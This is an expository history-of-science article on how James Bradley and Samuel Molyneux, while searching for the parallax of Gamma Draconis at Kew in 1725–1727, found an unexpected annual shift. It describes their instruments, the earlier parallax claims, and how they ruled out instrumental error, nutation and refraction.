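# Bradley's discovery of stellar aberration while searching for parallax

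## What was in dispute in 1725, and why did astronomers look for parallax?

The aberration of starlight is a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. It occurs because the Earth moves round the Sun while light takes time to travel, and it displaces a star by at most about 20.5 arcseconds (an arcsecond, written ″, is one 3,600th of a degree). James Bradley, professor of astronomy at Oxford, announced the discovery in *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley*, addressed to the Astronomer Royal, Edmond Halley. The Royal Society heard the letter in January 1729.

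In December 1725 Bradley joined Samuel Molyneux, an amateur astronomer with an estate at Kew, near London, to watch the star Gamma Draconis for annual parallax. Parallax and aberration are both yearly shifts in a star's apparent position, but parallax comes from the Earth's change of position, whereas aberration comes from its change of velocity. The two men found a shift far larger than they expected, and it came in the wrong months for parallax. The search for parallax grew out of a sixteenth-century argument about whether the Earth moves.

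### Two systems, the same planetary positions

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet that circles it once a year. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer who made the most accurate measurements before the telescope, published a different system in 1588. According to the Linda Hall Library, Tycho had the planets circle the Sun, while the Sun, Moon and stars circled a stationary Earth. The older system of Ptolemy, in which every body circles the Earth directly, lost its standing after Galileo's telescope showed that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's. Venus could have those phases only if it circled the Sun, as it does in both Copernicus's and Tycho's systems.

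The two surviving systems put the Sun, Moon and planets in exactly the same directions as seen from the Earth, although they look very different on paper. Astronomers observe only where a body lies relative to the Earth, and Tycho's rearrangement does not change any of those relative positions.

The Copernican system and Tycho's give each planet the same position relative to the Earth. If, measured in Sun–Earth distances, the Earth lies 1 unit to the left of the Sun and Mars 1.5 units to the left, a Copernican on the Earth finds the Sun 1 unit to the right and Mars half a unit to the left. Tycho kept the Earth still and would put the Sun 1 unit to its right. Mars would still lie 1.5 units to the left of the Sun, and so half a unit to the left of the Earth. The same holds for any planet on any date. If E and M are the positions of the Earth and Mars measured from the Sun, the Copernican sees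 Mars at M − E. In Tycho's system, the Sun lies at −E from the Earth and Mars at M from the Sun, so Mars lies at −E + M from the Earth, which is the same position. Any improvement to the orbits in one system, such as Kepler's ellipses, carries over to the other in the same way.

So measuring planetary positions, however accurately, could not settle whether Copernicus or Tycho was right. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes cases where current evidence can't decide between theories from cases where no possible evidence could. The tie between Copernicus and Tycho looked like the first, temporary kind, because their systems disagree about more than the planets. Tulodziecki notes in *Underdetermination and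 Theoretical Virtues* (2025) that new evidence eventually broke many such ties in the history of science, including the one between the particle and wave theories of light.

Some doubt that Tycho's system was ever a serious rival. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic System*, calls it implausible and points out that Galileo left it out of his 1632 *Dialogue*. This view has some merit if a theory has to do more than get positions right. Kepler had found laws that relate each planet's speed and period to its orbit. *Tycho's Tychonic system*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, points out that the Earth obeys these laws too, which is odd if the Earth is the one body standing still.

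Vanin also cites Robert Hooke in support, quoting his scorn for people whose tutors had drilled them in Ptolemy or Tycho. Hooke, the Royal Society experimenter who tried to measure parallax in 1669, was a convinced Copernican, but he still considered the case for a moving Earth incomplete. In *An Attempt to Prove the Motion of the Earth from Observations* (1674), he goes on to ask whether the Sun may not move "as Ticho supposes", and admits that the lack of any visible parallax had kept him from declaring outright for Copernicus.

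### What parallax should look like

In Tycho's system, the Earth stays in the same place among the stars all year, whereas in Copernicus's it travels round an orbit some 300 million kilometres across. An astronomer on a moving Earth would therefore see any given star from a slightly different place each month.

The Earth's position in June, its position in December and a star form a long, thin triangle. The short side runs across the Earth's orbit, and the two long sides are the lines of sight to the star. The angle where the long sides meet equals the change in the star's direction between the two dates. If the star were twice as far away, this angle would be half as big. Modern astronomers define the parallax as half this angle, which is the angle that the Sun–Earth distance would span seen from the star.

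In a triangle this thin, the angle in radians is the short side divided by the long side. One radian is 206,265″, so a star with a parallax of 1″ is 206,265 times as far away as the Sun. A centimetre seen from just over two kilometres spans the same angle. Hooke used the angle across the whole orbit, so his figure for the same star would be twice as large. Bradley probably did the same, since he placed a star with a parallax under 1″ at "above 400000" times the Sun's distance.

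To detect such a shift, Hooke and later Bradley measured a star's declination, its angular distance north or south of the celestial equator (the Earth's equator extended into the sky). This is best done near the zenith, the point straight overhead, because air barely affects light that comes straight down but bends light that enters at a slant, by an amount that varies with the weather. A star passes through the zenith if its declination equals the observer's latitude, and Gamma Draconis, at about 51½° north, passes almost directly over London. Williams (2004), in *Bradley, James*, says Molyneux chose the star for this reason. Hooke had chosen it for the same reason, and he was one of several astronomers who believed they had already seen a parallax.

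The star also had the advantage of lying about 15° from the pole of the ecliptic, the point in the sky at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit. By Hooke's geometry, its north–south swing from parallax, measured in declination, would be about 97 per cent (the sine of 75°) of the largest possible swing.

The Copernican theory also predicted when the shift should occur. Parallax always moves a nearby star towards the Sun's place in the sky, because the star appears shifted towards the side of the orbit opposite the Earth, where the Sun is. In December, Gamma Draconis passes overhead around noon, when the Sun is low in the south, so the star should be at its most southerly. In June, it passes overhead around midnight, when the Sun is below the northern horizon, so it should be at its most northerly. Near either extreme, its position should hardly change from day to day.

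### Why a missing parallax refuted nobody

Tycho had looked for parallax and found none. His best instruments were good to about one arcminute, or 60″, so if the Copernican view was right, the stars had to be at least about 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. Saturn, the most distant planet then known, is less than ten times as far. Tycho thought such a vast empty gap between Saturn and the stars was absurd, so he took the lack of visible parallax as evidence that the Earth stands still, while Copernicans took it as evidence that the gap is real.

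Neither side made a logical mistake. Predicting a visible shift from the Earth's motion also requires assuming that the stars are near enough for the instrument to detect it, which philosophers call an auxiliary assumption. If no shift appears, either the Earth is not moving or the stars are too distant, and the observation cannot show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the classic statement of this difficulty to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who concluded that there can be no "crucial experiment" that refutes one theory and establishes its rival at a stroke.

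Hooke had offered parallax as an *experimentum crucis* between Tycho and Copernicus. He dismissed earlier failures to find it because the naked eye can hardly separate two points less than a minute of arc apart, while Kepler had guessed at a parallax of about 24″ and the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli at about 10″. Neither Tycho nor Riccioli could have seen shifts that small, whatever accuracy they claimed for their instruments.

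But Hooke conceded that failing to find a parallax would not have changed his mind. He argued that nobody had ever measured the distance of a star, and that God could as easily have made the world "millions of millions of times bigger". The expected shift in the expected months would have been very hard to explain for anyone who held that the Earth stands still, while its absence would only have required a Copernican to accept a larger universe. The universe did turn out to be larger. The first parallax that astronomers generally accepted, which Friedrich Bessel published in 1838, was about a third of an arcsecond.

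### What Bradley could take for granted

By 1725 most astronomers in England accepted that the Earth moves without needing parallax as proof. In Newton's mechanics the Sun and planets attract one another and move about a common centre of gravity, which lies in or near the Sun because the Sun is so much heavier, so the Earth must move too. Bradley wrote that he did not expect most astronomers and philosophers of his day to deny that the Earth moves.

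Astronomers in 1725 had no direct evidence that the Earth moves around the Sun, and no measured distance to any star. Measuring a star's parallax would provide both. Bradley wrote that his observations began in the hope of "verifying and confirming" Hooke's.

He also expected little resistance to the idea that light takes time to travel. The Danish astronomer Ole Rømer had argued for it in Paris in 1676, and *A Demonstration Concerning the Motion of Light*, an anonymous English version of the French report, sets out the reasoning. The innermost of Jupiter's four moons then known orbits the planet about every 42½ hours and passes through its shadow each time, so its eclipses can serve as a clock. The clock seems to run slow when the Earth is moving away from Jupiter, because the light from each eclipse has farther to travel than the light from the one before, and fast when the Earth is approaching.

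The difference is too small to notice over a single revolution of the moon, but Rømer found that it became considerable over forty. He calculated that light needs 22 minutes to cross the whole width of the Earth's orbit (the modern figure is just under 17). Early in September 1676 he told the Academy of Sciences that the moon's eclipses would run late that autumn. On 9 November the moon came out of the shadow 10 minutes later than the August observations implied.

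The result was disputed at first. Tuinstra (2004), in *Rømer and the Finite Speed of Light*, counts Newton and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens among those who welcomed it, and Hooke and Rømer's Paris colleague Jean-Dominique Cassini among its opponents. Lequeux, an astronomer at the Paris Observatory, has found support there for the view that Cassini himself proposed the idea first and then abandoned it.

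Rømer's delay did not help settle the older argument over whether the Earth moves. The distance between the Earth and Jupiter varies by the same amount in Tycho's system as in Copernicus's, so someone who believed the Earth was stationary could also accept that light has a finite speed.

The dates in Bradley's letter follow the Julian calendar, which England still used. According to Obliquity's *A Brief History of the Calendar*, it ran ten days behind the Continent's calendar until 1700 and eleven days behind after that. Bradley first observed Gamma Draconis on 3 December 1725, which is 14 December in the modern calendar. The English legal year also began on 25 March, one of the inconveniences Parliament cited when it passed the *Calendar (New Style) Act 1750*. This is why the Royal Society's catalogue lists the *Letter, from James Bradley to Edmond Halley* as read on 9 January 1728, which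 is 20 January 1729 in the modern calendar. Parliament removed the eleven-day difference in 1752 by making 14 September follow 2 September.

The eleven-day calendar difference matters to the parallax search because the seasons follow the Sun, not the calendar. The winter solstice of 1725 fell on about 10 December in the calendar Bradley used. He made his first observation a week earlier, at a time of year when parallax should have barely changed Gamma Draconis's apparent position.

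## Who had seen the stars shift before, and what was different at Kew?

By 1725 astronomers in London, Greenwich and Paris had reported yearly shifts in four stars. Aberration affects every star, so all their measurements contained it, and a good instrument of the time could detect a shift of its size, up to 20.5″ either way. The shifts they reported in the Pole Star, and in the timings of Sirius and Arcturus, were probably aberration. The two results that looked most like parallax, Hooke's on Gamma Draconis and a later one on the height of Sirius, were mostly error.

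### Hooke's four readings

In 1669 Hooke opened holes through the roof and floor of his rooms at Gresham College in London and observed lying on a couch, looking straight up. His lens, which formed an image 36 feet below it, sat in a tube that stuck out through the roof. The eyepiece and a measuring frame were on a table nailed to the floor below, and most of the distance between the lens and the eyepiece had no tube. To find the point directly beneath the lens, Hooke hung two long plumb lines from a bar across it and let their lead weights settle in a vessel of water.

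Hooke published four measurements of how far north of his zenith mark Gamma Draconis passed. The distance was about 2′12″ on 6 July, much the same on 9 July, 2′6″ on 6 August, and 1′48″ or 1′50″ on 21 October. So the star had moved south by 22–24″. Finnegan, in *William and Samuel Molyneux*, gives only 24″. Parallax would also have moved the star south between July and October, by a little over three-quarters of its yearly range, and Hooke put the whole parallax at 27 or 30″. Bad weather and illness then stopped him, and an accident broke the lens.

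In *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*, Timberlake (2012) plots Hooke's four readings of Gamma Draconis and finds that they fit the pattern for parallax. But the star's true parallax is only a few hundredths of an arcsecond, far too small to explain them. Aberration can't explain them either, because it moves the star the other way at that season. According to the table Bradley later published, the star should have been about 6″ further north on 21 October than on 6 July, so Hooke was wrong by nearly 30″.

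Hooke's own account suggests a source for an error of this size. When he returned to the instrument after a few days, he often found that the plumb lines had moved by more than a minute of arc. He blamed this mainly on the tube above the roof, which bent towards the south on warm days. He reset the measuring frame before and after each observation, but the shift he was trying to find was only half a minute. Timberlake thinks Hooke saw what he wanted to see, and Hooke's contemporaries did not find his four readings convincing.

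Hooke wanted a solid tower or a deep well to hold his instrument steady, and astronomers tried both. In 1677 he and Christopher Wren planned to use the Monument to the Great Fire, a hollow column 202 feet high, but passing coaches and carts kept it shaking. Two years later John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, mounted a lens of 87 feet focal length over a well at Greenwich. According to Finnegan, the lens was very poor, conditions at the bottom of the well were appalling, and Flamsteed recorded only two observations.

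### A real shift in the Pole Star

The Pole Star gave better results. In 1671 Jean Picard, a French astronomer who was among the first to measure positions with cross-hairs in a telescope, noticed that the star's height varied with the seasons. Secondary accounts usually put the variation at about 40″ a year, but the University of Sheffield's *The Rise of the Telescope* reports that his instruments detected seasonal shifts of 15–20″. Either figure is consistent with aberration, which moves the Pole Star about 20″ to each side of its average position, or about 40″ in total.

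Flamsteed found the same variation at Greenwich. From 1689 he measured the star's height with a mural arc, a graduated arc mounted on a north-south wall. The arc had a radius of 79½ inches, so a shift of 40″ covered only about 1/65 of an inch on its scale. He continued observing for several years, and in 1698 he told the Oxford mathematician John Wallis that the Pole Star had a parallax of 40″.

Jacques Cassini, the son of Rømer's colleague Jean-Dominique, accepted Flamsteed's measurements but not the parallax. Museo della Specola's *The contribution of Eustachio Manfredi to studies on aberration of light* explains that Flamsteed had failed to allow for the tilt between the Earth's equator and its orbit. (The Royal Society's catalogue credits the criticism to the father, but the paper of 1699 was the son's.)

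The tilt determines when parallax should move the star towards the pole and when away from it. In the 1690s the Pole Star lay a little over two degrees from the pole, on the side where the Sun stands at the end of March. Parallax shifts a star towards the Sun, so it would have put the Pole Star furthest from the pole in spring and closest in autumn. Flamsteed instead measured its greatest and least distances near midsummer and midwinter, a quarter of a year from the dates parallax requires but in line with aberration. Flamsteed was not persuaded, and complained to Wren in 1702 that Cassini had misunderstood him.

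Newton suspected a different cause, a nutation (nodding) of the Earth's axis, which would also change the star's distance from the pole. Flamsteed answered this in a letter he began in 1700 and seems never to have sent. He argued that any nutation had reduced the parallax he measured, so the true parallax must be larger. He also admitted that the wall carrying his arc had moved, and thought the measurement needed an instrument with a radius of 15 or 20 feet.

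### Sirius and Arcturus from Paris

In 1714 and 1715 Jacques Cassini looked for parallax by measuring the height of Sirius with a telescope fixed in the north–south plane. He found a variation that corresponded to a parallax of 8″ on either side of the average. This was close to the parallax of about 7½″ implied by Huygens's estimate, based on the star's brightness, that Sirius was about 28,000 times as far away as the Sun. The agreement was a coincidence, because Sirius is about twenty times farther away than Huygens estimated.

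Sirius was a bad choice for Paris, where it never rises more than about 25° above the horizon. Air bends light arriving at that angle by about two arcminutes, and a 20°C difference between summer and winter changes the bending by about 9″. That is more than half of the 16″ between Cassini's extreme measurements. Aberration moves Sirius by up to 13″ north and south, with its extremes in early spring and early autumn, and accurate measurements would have shown this. Since Cassini's could be mistaken for parallax, they must have contained errors about as large as the effect he claimed. Halley published a critique of the result in 1721.

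Cassini's cousin Giacomo Filippo Maraldi avoided the trouble with refraction by measuring times instead of heights. In 1704 and 1705 he recorded when Sirius and Arcturus crossed the meridian, the north–south line through the zenith, and found that the interval between them varied over the year. Refraction hardly affects these times, because it raises a star on the meridian without moving it east or west. Aberration shifts the two stars' apparent positions east and west at different seasons, so the interval between them, about seven and a half hours, changes by nearly five seconds over the year. To detect this change, Maraldi needed a clock accurate to about a second over those hours.

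The Bologna astronomer Eustachio Manfredi reviewed all these results in 1729. He found that parallax could account for Hooke's readings and Cassini's heights of Sirius, but not for Flamsteed's measurements or the Paris timings. The latter two were the better measurements. According to Timberlake, Flamsteed had measured aberration but thought it was parallax, while Cassini recognised only that it was not parallax.

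Cassini could show that the Pole Star's motion had the wrong timing for parallax, but he could not identify the cause from that. An observer tracking one star with an instrument mounted on a wall that moved could not easily distinguish a new motion of the stars from a nodding of the Earth's axis or a shift in the instrument. The Paris timings involved two stars but gave only the difference between them. According to Finnegan, Flamsteed's critics in 1699 also included Ole Rømer, whose work on Jupiter's moons supplied half of the eventual explanation.

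Bradley's own first search for parallax could not have revealed aberration. In 1718 and 1719 he and his uncle, the clergyman and astronomer James Pound, observed two double stars, Gamma Virginis and Castor. They hoped that one star of a pair would be much nearer than the other and would shift against it. This is a good way to look for parallax, and Bessel succeeded in 1838 by measuring a star against its neighbours. But aberration moves both stars of a close pair by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

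### Graham's telescope

Molyneux set out to repeat Hooke's experiment with fewer of its faults. In 1721 he considered buying Flamsteed's mural arc, but he eventually ordered a new telescope from George Graham, a London clockmaker and the leading maker of precision instruments. Molyneux described the telescope in a manuscript, *A description of an instrument set up at Kew in Surrey*, now in the Bodleian Library. Busch used that description when he recalculated Bradley's results at the Königsberg observatory for *Reduction of the Observations Made by Bradley at Kew and Wansted* (1838).

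Much of the plan, including the choice of star, was Hooke's. At Kew, Gamma Draconis passes within a few arcminutes of the zenith, where the air displaces it by less than a tenth of an arcsecond. It is also bright enough to see through a telescope in daylight, as Hooke had discovered. An observer needs this to follow the star all year, because in December it passes overhead around noon.

Graham's telescope was a tube of soldered tin about 24 feet long and 4 inches across. It weighed just over 27 pounds and hung inside a square wooden case. Two pivots at the top, level with the lens, rested on supports attached to a brick chimney that Busch said was 300 years old. The tube could swing a little north or south on these pivots. Its lower end came down into the room below, where the observer lay on a couch with his head to the east and looked up through the eyepiece.

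The eyepiece magnified about 65 times, so one arcsecond looked about as large as one arcminute does to the naked eye. Hooke thought that was roughly the smallest angle the eye could make out.

A plumb line of silver wire hung down the west side of the tube, with its weight in water to stop it swinging. Graham had fixed a small brass plate, marked with a black dot, near the eyepiece. When the wire crossed the middle of the dot, the tube was pointing in a standard direction close to the vertical. The observer checked this through a small magnifying lens to avoid misjudging the alignment by looking from one side.

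A fine screw, mounted on a frame on the same chimney, pushed the lower end of the tube north or south. A weight on a string, running over a pulley, pulled the tube back against the screw so that there was no slack between them. To take a measurement, the observer:

1. turned the screw until the plumb line crossed the dot, and noted the reading on the screw;
2. turned it again until the star, as it crossed the meridian, ran along a horizontal wire in the eyepiece, and noted the new reading;
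3. usually went back to the dot, to check that nothing had moved in the meantime.

The difference between the readings gave the star's angle from the standard direction. Any fixed direction would do, not just the true zenith, because Molyneux only needed to know whether the angle changed during the year.

### What one turn of the screw meant

Busch used two measurements of the instrument to convert screw readings into angles. Forty-two turns of the screw moved the end of the tube by an inch, and the focal length was 24 feet 3.15 inches, or 291.15 inches. The tube swung about the centre of the lens, so one turn moved its lower end 1/42 of an inch along a circle with a radius of 291.15 inches. The angle is 1/42 divided by 291.15, or about 0.0000818 radians. Multiplying by 206,265 converts this to 16.87 arcseconds. The head of the screw had 17 equal divisions, so each was worth 0.99″, and an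 observer could read divisions as arcseconds with an error of less than one per cent.

Busch works through the observation of 21 December 1725 (1 January 1726 in the modern calendar). With the plumb line on the dot, the screw read 8.00 divisions before the observation and 8.33 after it, an average of 8.17. With the star on the wire, it read 11.75. This was 3.58 divisions above the average, which put the star 3.55″ from the standard direction. The two settings on the dot differed by only a third of an arcsecond.

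Other tests gave similarly good results. In a passage Finnegan quotes, Molyneux says he could always set the instrument to within half an arcsecond. In another trial, he disturbed the plumb line ten times, and it came back each time to within a sixth of an arcsecond.

### Why the chimney could move

Flamsteed's moving wall had spoiled his measurements, and Molyneux's telescope at Kew hung from a chimney wall that could also move. If the chimney leaned a little between one month and the next, it would tilt the tube and carry the screw with it, but the plumb line would still hang straight down. The observer would have to turn the screw further to bring the dot back to the wire, and further by the same amount to reach the star, so the difference between the two readings would stay the same.

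If the chimney had shifted enough to add ten divisions to every reading on 21 December, the screw would have read 18.17 at the dot and 21.75 at the star, and the difference would still have been 3.58. A shift could cause an error only if it happened in the few minutes between the two settings, and the second check on the dot was meant to catch that.

Hooke had used plumb lines for the same purpose, but he had to take his eyepiece and measuring frame away, let the lines hang down through the table, mark where they fell, remove the lines and put the frame back under the marks. At Kew the lens, the dot and the eyepiece wires were parts of one tube, the plumb line hung beside it during the observation, and a single screw measured both settings.

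This mattered more than size. Hooke's errors were much larger, even though an arcsecond covered about 1/480 of an inch in his instrument and only about 1/710 in Molyneux's. Bradley gave Graham most of the credit for the improvement, and wrote that without it "we might yet have remained in great Uncertainty" about parallax. The design also made it practical to keep observing. Busch counts 83 observations of Gamma Draconis at Kew over two years, against Hooke's four.

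The plumb line did not guard against changes in the tube itself. If the lens slipped slightly in its mounting, or the plate with the dot moved, every later reading would be off by the same amount, and Gamma Draconis would seem to have shifted. A second star could expose the fault, because it would seem to shift by the same amount in the same direction. But Bradley says the telescope could be turned through only seven or eight arcminutes, which left very few stars to choose from. He later had Graham build one with a much wider range for use at Wanstead.

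The observers also made a mistake in the first weeks. The star's path was not quite parallel to the horizontal wire, so a reading depended on where along the wire they took it. They noticed this on 18 December 1725, and from then on they took care to set the star on the wire as it crossed the meridian. Busch places little reliance on the earlier observations, including all four that Bradley used as his starting point.

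## What did Gamma Draconis do, and how were other causes ruled out?

Molyneux and Bradley measured Gamma Draconis on 3, 5, 11 and 12 December 1725. Bradley writes that they found no material difference between the four measurements and saw no need for more that season, since parallax should barely have moved the star for weeks around the solstice. He happened to be at Kew on 17 December and prepared the telescope again, mainly out of curiosity, and found that the star passed a little farther south than before.

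Finnegan quotes Molyneux's account of that observation. Molyneux put the shift at two or three arcseconds, "directly contrary to that of the annual parallax", and at first suspected that the reference mark on the tube was badly placed. When they measured again three days later, the star was further south still. (Bradley's letter dates this to 20 December and the Kew observing book to 21 December. Fisher (2009), in *Conjectures and reputations*, puts the difference down to astronomers counting their days from noon and everyone else from midnight.)

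Gamma Draconis had probably been moving since the observations began. Bradley later measured its speed in this part of its path as about an arcsecond every three days, so it would have gone 3″ south between 3 and 12 December. The first four measurements, which Busch distrusted because of the tilted wire, did not show this shift. They were the only observations that agreed with parallax, apparently because of measurement error.

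By the beginning of March 1726, Gamma Draconis was 20″ south of its December position and had stopped moving. By mid-April it was moving back north, and at the beginning of June it was at its December position again. It was then moving so quickly that Bradley and Molyneux expected it to go as far north as it had gone south. In September it stopped again, 39″ north of its March position. In December 1726 it was back where it had started, once they had allowed for precession, a slow drift of the Earth's axis that changes this star's declination by about an arcsecond a year.

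| | What parallax predicts | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| December | Furthest south, almost still | Near the middle of its range, moving south |
| March | Middle of its range, moving north | Furthest south, almost still |
| June | Furthest north, almost still | Middle of its range, moving north |
| September | Middle of its range, moving south | Furthest north, almost still |

Gamma Draconis moved north from March to June and south from September to December, as parallax requires, but it moved the wrong way in the other two quarters. Let θ be the angle the Earth has travelled round the Sun since the winter solstice. A parallax of size p would put the star p × cos θ south of its average position, but it was actually about 19.5″ × sin θ south. The observed curve has the same shape as the parallax curve but runs three months later all year. Changing p changes only the height of the parallax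 curve, so it cannot remove the delay.

The same comparison shows that parallax could have contributed little to the measurements. Parallax would shift the star most between December and June, but the star was in the same place on the two dates compared.

### Could the telescope have been at fault?

Bradley and Molyneux first suspected that their own observing errors had caused the shift. Repeating the measurement weakened that suspicion, as did Molyneux's trials on 29 December, in which he disturbed the plumb line and let it settle. By March the shift was forty times the half-arcsecond to which he could set the instrument. Fisher thinks the partners gave up on error gradually and were almost certain by March that they had found something new in nature.

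A part of the telescope might still have been slipping or bending. Bradley took the star's return after twelve months as "sufficient Proof" that it was not. This is a good argument against a loose lens, which would be unlikely to return to the same place, but a weaker one against heat. A tin tube fixed to a chimney expands in summer and shrinks in winter, and any error this caused would also recur every year. Bradley answered that the motion was too regular to depend on the weather, which differs from year to year.

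From January 1726 the observers also measured a faint star that Molyneux called "Telescopica in Auriga", now known as 35 Camelopardalis. Finnegan lists observations on 3, 7 and 15 January and 3 February. In those weeks the faint star moved north while Gamma Draconis moved south, which a fault in the telescope tube alone could not explain.

### Testing for a nodding Earth

The observers used 35 Camelopardalis mainly to test for nutation, the nodding of the Earth's axis that Newton had suspected of causing Flamsteed's Pole Star results.

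35 Camelopardalis suited the test because it lies almost exactly across the pole from Gamma Draconis. Both stars are about 51½° north of the celestial equator, so both pass almost overhead at Kew. If the pole tips towards Gamma Draconis by a small angle n, that star is closer to the pole and its declination rises by n, while 35 Camelopardalis is further from the pole and its declination falls by n. If the pole tips in another direction, both changes shrink by nearly the same factor. So a nod of any size, in any direction, should move the two stars by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions.

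Between March and September, Gamma Draconis moved north and the control star, 35 Camelopardalis, moved south, as they would if the Earth's axis were nodding. But Gamma Draconis moved 39″ and the control star only 19″. A nod large enough to explain the first motion would have moved the control star 20″ further than it went, and the instrument was too accurate for an error of that size.

From March to September, Gamma Draconis moved 39″ closer to the pole, while 35 Camelopardalis, on the opposite side of the pole, moved 19″ further away. The angle between them therefore shrank by 20″. A change in the tilt of the Earth's axis cannot explain this, because it does not alter the angle between two stars.

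The test showed that nutation alone could not explain the motion, and the stars' opposite directions showed that an instrumental fault alone could not either. But two stars were not enough to rule out a combination of the two causes. A nod of the Earth's axis that moved each star 29″, combined with a seasonal drift of 10″ in the telescope, would have produced exactly 39″ of motion one way and 19″ the other. Ruling that out took more stars and preferably another telescope.

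It is unclear when the partners gave up on nutation. Bradley writes that they "soon" found it insufficient, but also that they compared the two stars on the same days at different seasons. Stephen Rigaud, the Oxford astronomer who edited Bradley's papers in 1832, noticed that these statements are hard to reconcile, because comparing seasons takes most of a year. In a passage Finnegan quotes, Rigaud describes a letter dated 2 July 1726 in which Bradley still discusses nutation as the cause. Rigaud concludes that the observers didn't yet regard their test as complete.

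The uncertainty comes partly from the control star, which crosses the meridian in daylight for much of the year and is too faint to see then. In 1992 Fisher looked for it with a small telescope whose aperture was reduced to an inch. He could not find it in bright summer daylight, though he acknowledges that Bradley's much longer instruments might have done better. The Kew observers measured it on 20 February 1726 and not again until 28 September, when Bradley got up before dawn.

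By Bradley's later figures, Gamma Draconis should have moved about 10″ between 3 January and 20 February, and the control star about 5″. The disagreement with nutation was large enough to notice by late February, but it rested on a handful of observations of the faint control star. Fisher argues from the observing book that the partners must have dropped nutation before March 1726, and that the dates on the documents Rigaud relied on cannot be right. Finnegan thinks they could not rule it out with confidence until the autumn. This view seems safer because it doesn't require setting aside a dated letter.

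### What Molyneux told Newton

Before the matter was settled, the observers at Kew found "a certain nutation in the earth" that they could not explain. Molyneux believed it "destroyed entirely the Newtonian system", and told Newton so. John Conduitt, who was married to Newton's niece and collected anecdotes for a life of Newton, heard this from Molyneux. He recorded it in about 1730 in his *'Miscellanea' (assorted notes and anecdotes concerning Newton)*, which the Newton Project published in 2006.

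Newton predicted that the Earth's axis should nod slightly twice a year. The Sun's pull on the Earth's equatorial bulge tips the axis, and it acts in the same way at the June and December solstices. In the third edition of the *Principia*, published in 1726, Newton added that the motion must be "scarcely perceptible". Busch later used a value of about 0.6″ either way. By 13 February 1726, Gamma Draconis had moved more than one full turn of the screw, or 17″, past its reference mark. Molyneux had reason to be alarmed, because if the axis was nodding this much, gravity as Newton described it could not be the cause.

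Molyneux struggled to decide how to tell Newton, who was 83 and in poor health, and eventually did so gradually and as gently as he could. Newton replied, "it may be so, there is no arguing against facts & experiments". Conduitt took this as evidence of how little Newton cared for fame. The quotation may not be accurate word for word, because Conduitt wrote it down about four years later, when Newton and Molyneux were both dead and he was collecting stories to Newton's credit. But he had no obvious reason to invent a claim that Newton's whole system was wrong.

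According to Fisher, Bradley and Graham did not know that Molyneux had approached Newton. Molyneux himself may have had doubts. Finnegan places his conversation with Newton after 13 February 1726, but on that day Molyneux wrote in the observing book that he suspected "an extraordinary diurnal refraction in the air". He had noticed that the stars he observed at night gave consistent results, while Gamma Draconis, which he was then observing by day, kept moving.

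### Air and the plumb line

Ordinary refraction is far too weak near the zenith to explain the shift, so the partners considered whether the Earth's motion could distort the atmosphere. If space contained a thin medium that resisted the Earth as it moved, the atmosphere would be drawn into an egg shape, with its long axis along the Earth's path and the Earth nearer the front end. Light from a star overhead would then meet the top of the atmosphere at a slant and bend.

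This idea was plausible. The bending would make a star overhead appear shifted in the direction of the Earth's travel, which turns through a full circle every year. For Gamma Draconis, the extremes would come in March and September, as observed. Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, wrote that Bradley and Molyneux considered the idea only "for a moment". But Finnegan dates it to March 1726 and quotes a note of 18 June in which Molyneux still called the hypothesis "a probable conjecture to be examined by further observations".

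Bradley doesn't say how they ruled out refraction by a distorted atmosphere. He writes only that he considered what refraction might do and that "nothing satisfactory occurred". Fisher doubts that the two stars at Kew could have tested the idea, because one was invisible by day. He points instead to a theoretical objection that follows from Newton's account of motion through fluids. A medium dense enough to distort the atmosphere would also slow the planets, and they would gradually spiral into the Sun.

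The telescope measured every angle from a plumb line, so if the line changed direction during the year, the stars would seem to move. Bradley says this explanation "upon Trial proved insufficient", but he doesn't describe the trial. The two stars are evidence against the simplest version, in which the line hung slightly too far north, day and night, for weeks. That would have displaced both stars in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions.

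### A telescope that could reach more stars

By the end of 1726 the observers at Kew could describe well how Gamma Draconis moved, but they did not know why. According to Bradley's letter, as printed in *Miscellaneous works and correspondence of James Bradley*, they had found that a star's distance from its extreme position was nearly proportional to the "versed sine" (1 minus the cosine) of the Sun's distance from the equinox. For Gamma Draconis, this puts the star 19.5″ × (1 − cos φ) south of its northernmost position when the Sun has moved through an angle φ since the September equinox. The star moves 2.6″ in the first month, 7.1″ in the second and nearly 10″ in the third, then slows down again as March approaches.

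The rule suggested that the cause was related to the Sun's position relative to the equinoxes. But the two stars the observers had followed most closely both lie near the solstitial colure, the circle on the sky through the celestial poles and the two solstice points. The observers could not tell from these stars whether a star a quarter of the way round the sky would also reach its extremes at the equinoxes.

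The Kew telescope could not settle this because it had only a few arcminutes of travel. By Busch's count, 83 of the 107 usable observations were of Gamma Draconis, 12 of 35 Camelopardalis, 7 of Alpha Persei and 5 of a star in Ursa Major. To make some of these observations, Molyneux had to push the eyepiece mounting "as far as I could".

Bradley therefore asked Graham for a telescope of his own and put it up on 19 August 1727 at Wanstead, in the house of his uncle's widow. He wanted a telescope close at hand and a separate instrument to check the Kew results, but above all he wanted to see how other stars behaved. Molyneux helped him install it, but had recently joined the board that ran the navy and had less time for astronomy. Observations at Kew stopped at the end of that December, and Molyneux died the following April.

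The house had no room for a 24-foot telescope, so Bradley settled for 12½ feet. He found it still reliable to half an arcsecond. The main improvement was a brass arc at the lower end, marked every five arcminutes, in place of the single dot on the Kew tube. The arc reached 6¼° on either side of the zenith. Bradley set the plumb line on whichever mark was nearest to the star and used the screw to measure the remaining angle.

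Busch describes the first observation, made on the day the telescope went up. Bradley set the plumb line on the mark for 38°25′ from the pole, then turned the screw until Gamma Draconis ran along the wire. This took 2 turns and 4.6 divisions, or 1′11.8″, so the star was 38°26′11.8″ from the pole.

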